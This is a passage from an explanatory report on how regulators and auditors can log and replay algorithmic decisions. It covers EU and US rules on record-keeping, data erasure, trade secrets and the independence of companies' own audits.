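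Under the EU AI Act, regulated financial firms keep their AI logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. Financial supervisors normally enforce the Act for AI that is directly connected with financial services.

Trading rules are much stricter about logs. Under the EU's MiFID II rules, high-frequency trading firms must keep time-ordered records of all their orders, including cancelled ones, for five years. Their clocks must stay within 100 microseconds of the official time. Firms that trade by algorithm must test their systems before using or substantially updating them, and review them every year. For each material change to the software, they must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

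These records are good enough to reconstruct what happened, but working out what would have happened if an algorithm had acted differently is harder. Suppose an auditor reruns the market with a trading algorithm that sells half as many shares. Other traders would have seen different prices and placed different orders, so the recorded market soon stops being a reliable guide. Fixed-log replay has the same problem, and more precise records of the original trades don't solve it.

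### No regulator requires counterfactual replay by name

None of these rules uses the term "counterfactual replay" or requires the practice. There appears to be no published case in which a regulator reran a learning system with a different rule, or without some of its data, and based its decision on the result. Regulators may have done so confidentially.

After US share prices briefly collapsed on 6 May 2010, staff at the two main market regulators rebuilt the record of orders to explain the crash. They did not try to work out what would have happened under other rules.

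The closest legal support for replaying decisions comes from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in February 2025. An Austrian company had refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. It suggested that an explanation could be adequate if it showed how far different personal data would have changed the result.

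A company could provide that explanation by rerunning the decision with one input changed. For example, it might find that the customer would have passed the check with two more years at the same address. The court suggested this method but didn't require it. The rerun covers only one decision and wouldn't show which past data had led the system to penalise recent moves.

### Erasing data or keeping it replayable

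EU data protection law lets people have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, and it forbids organisations from keeping it longer than necessary. Keeping a full log raises a serious privacy concern. For a 90-day HeartSteps trial, the log would hold up to 450 records for each person, many showing whether they were at home or at work, and anyone who stole it could learn a great deal about their routines.

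But people can't challenge a decision if the evidence has been deleted. The law makes some exceptions for this reason. An organisation can refuse to erase data that another law requires it to keep, or that it needs for legal claims. People can also ask an organisation to keep their data but stop using it for other purposes, which suits someone who is preparing a complaint. These exceptions don't justify keeping every record indefinitely in case an auditor wants it.

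When users share one learning system, erasing one person's records can also disrupt audits of decisions about other people. If an Oralytics participant's records were erased, rerunning the weekly updates that used them would no longer reproduce the stored values. For a simple rule whose update depends only on totals across all users, the operator could keep the totals and discard the individual rows. An auditor could then check the updates, but couldn't find out what any one person's data had contributed.

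Old models can raise the same issue. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, so erasing the data may not settle whether a company can keep the model. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has made companies destroy models. In 2021, it required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The order stopped the company from profiting from data it shouldn't have used, but once the models are deleted, nobody can rerun them to find out whom they misidentified.

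The amended AI Act contains a similar conflict. It lets companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An auditor who doubts the correction a year later can't repeat the test on the same records.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the log's versions, seeds and action probabilities longer than sensitive inputs such as location or health data, because they reveal much less about a person. The operator could encrypt the sensitive inputs, give the key to an outside body, and delete the inputs on a fixed date unless someone has opened a dispute.

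### Trade secrets and outside access

Companies have some good reasons to keep their systems private. Competitors could copy a ranking rule, and spammers who understood it could exploit it. Conversation logs contain other people's secrets as well as the company's. The argument for access is that secrecy protects faulty systems as well as good ones. Outsiders can sometimes use public substitutes such as WildChat, but they get rougher estimates and can't use them to explain a particular private decision.

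In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice held that a company can't refuse an explanation merely by calling the information a trade secret. It must show the disputed material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Similarly, under the Digital Services Act, a platform can object to an approved researcher's request that would expose trade secrets or create a significant security risk, but it must propose another way of providing suitable data.

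An auditor may not need a copy of the system to replay its decisions. The auditor could specify the alteration, and the company could run the replay on its own computers and share only the totals. This protects the code, but the auditor must be sure that the company is running the version that made the decisions. To check, the auditor could first pick several hundred logged decisions at random and see whether the system reproduces them.

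### Whether a company's own replay is independent evidence

A company's replay of its own system is evidence, but it isn't independent. The company chooses the question, the records and the number of reruns, and can withhold an unfavorable result. xAI, for instance, published its conclusion about Grok's instructions but not the test results behind it.

The argument for letting companies run their own replays is that nobody else has the data, the old versions and the knowledge to do it well. Some companies also report unflattering results. OpenAI's researchers, for example, disclosed how badly their calculator-hacking forecast had failed. This openness makes their work more credible, but outsiders still can't check it against the private conversations.

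The rules differ in how much independence they require. For most listed uses, the AI Act lets providers assess their own systems. The 2011 US banking guidance accepted checks by a bank's own staff if they were sufficiently independent of the people who built and used the model. The Digital Services Act is the strictest, since its auditors can't have sold the platform related services in the previous year, audit it for more than 10 years in a row or take a fee that depends on the result. The platform still chooses and pays them, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

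An outsider can make an internal replay much more trustworthy without running all of it. The most useful steps are to choose the question and the measure before seeing results, draw the sample of decisions, and compare the log with fingerprints that the company deposited earlier. The outsider should also receive every run, including failed ones, and repeat a few of them independently. If the company won't allow any of this, a regulator should treat the replay as the company's own account of what happened.
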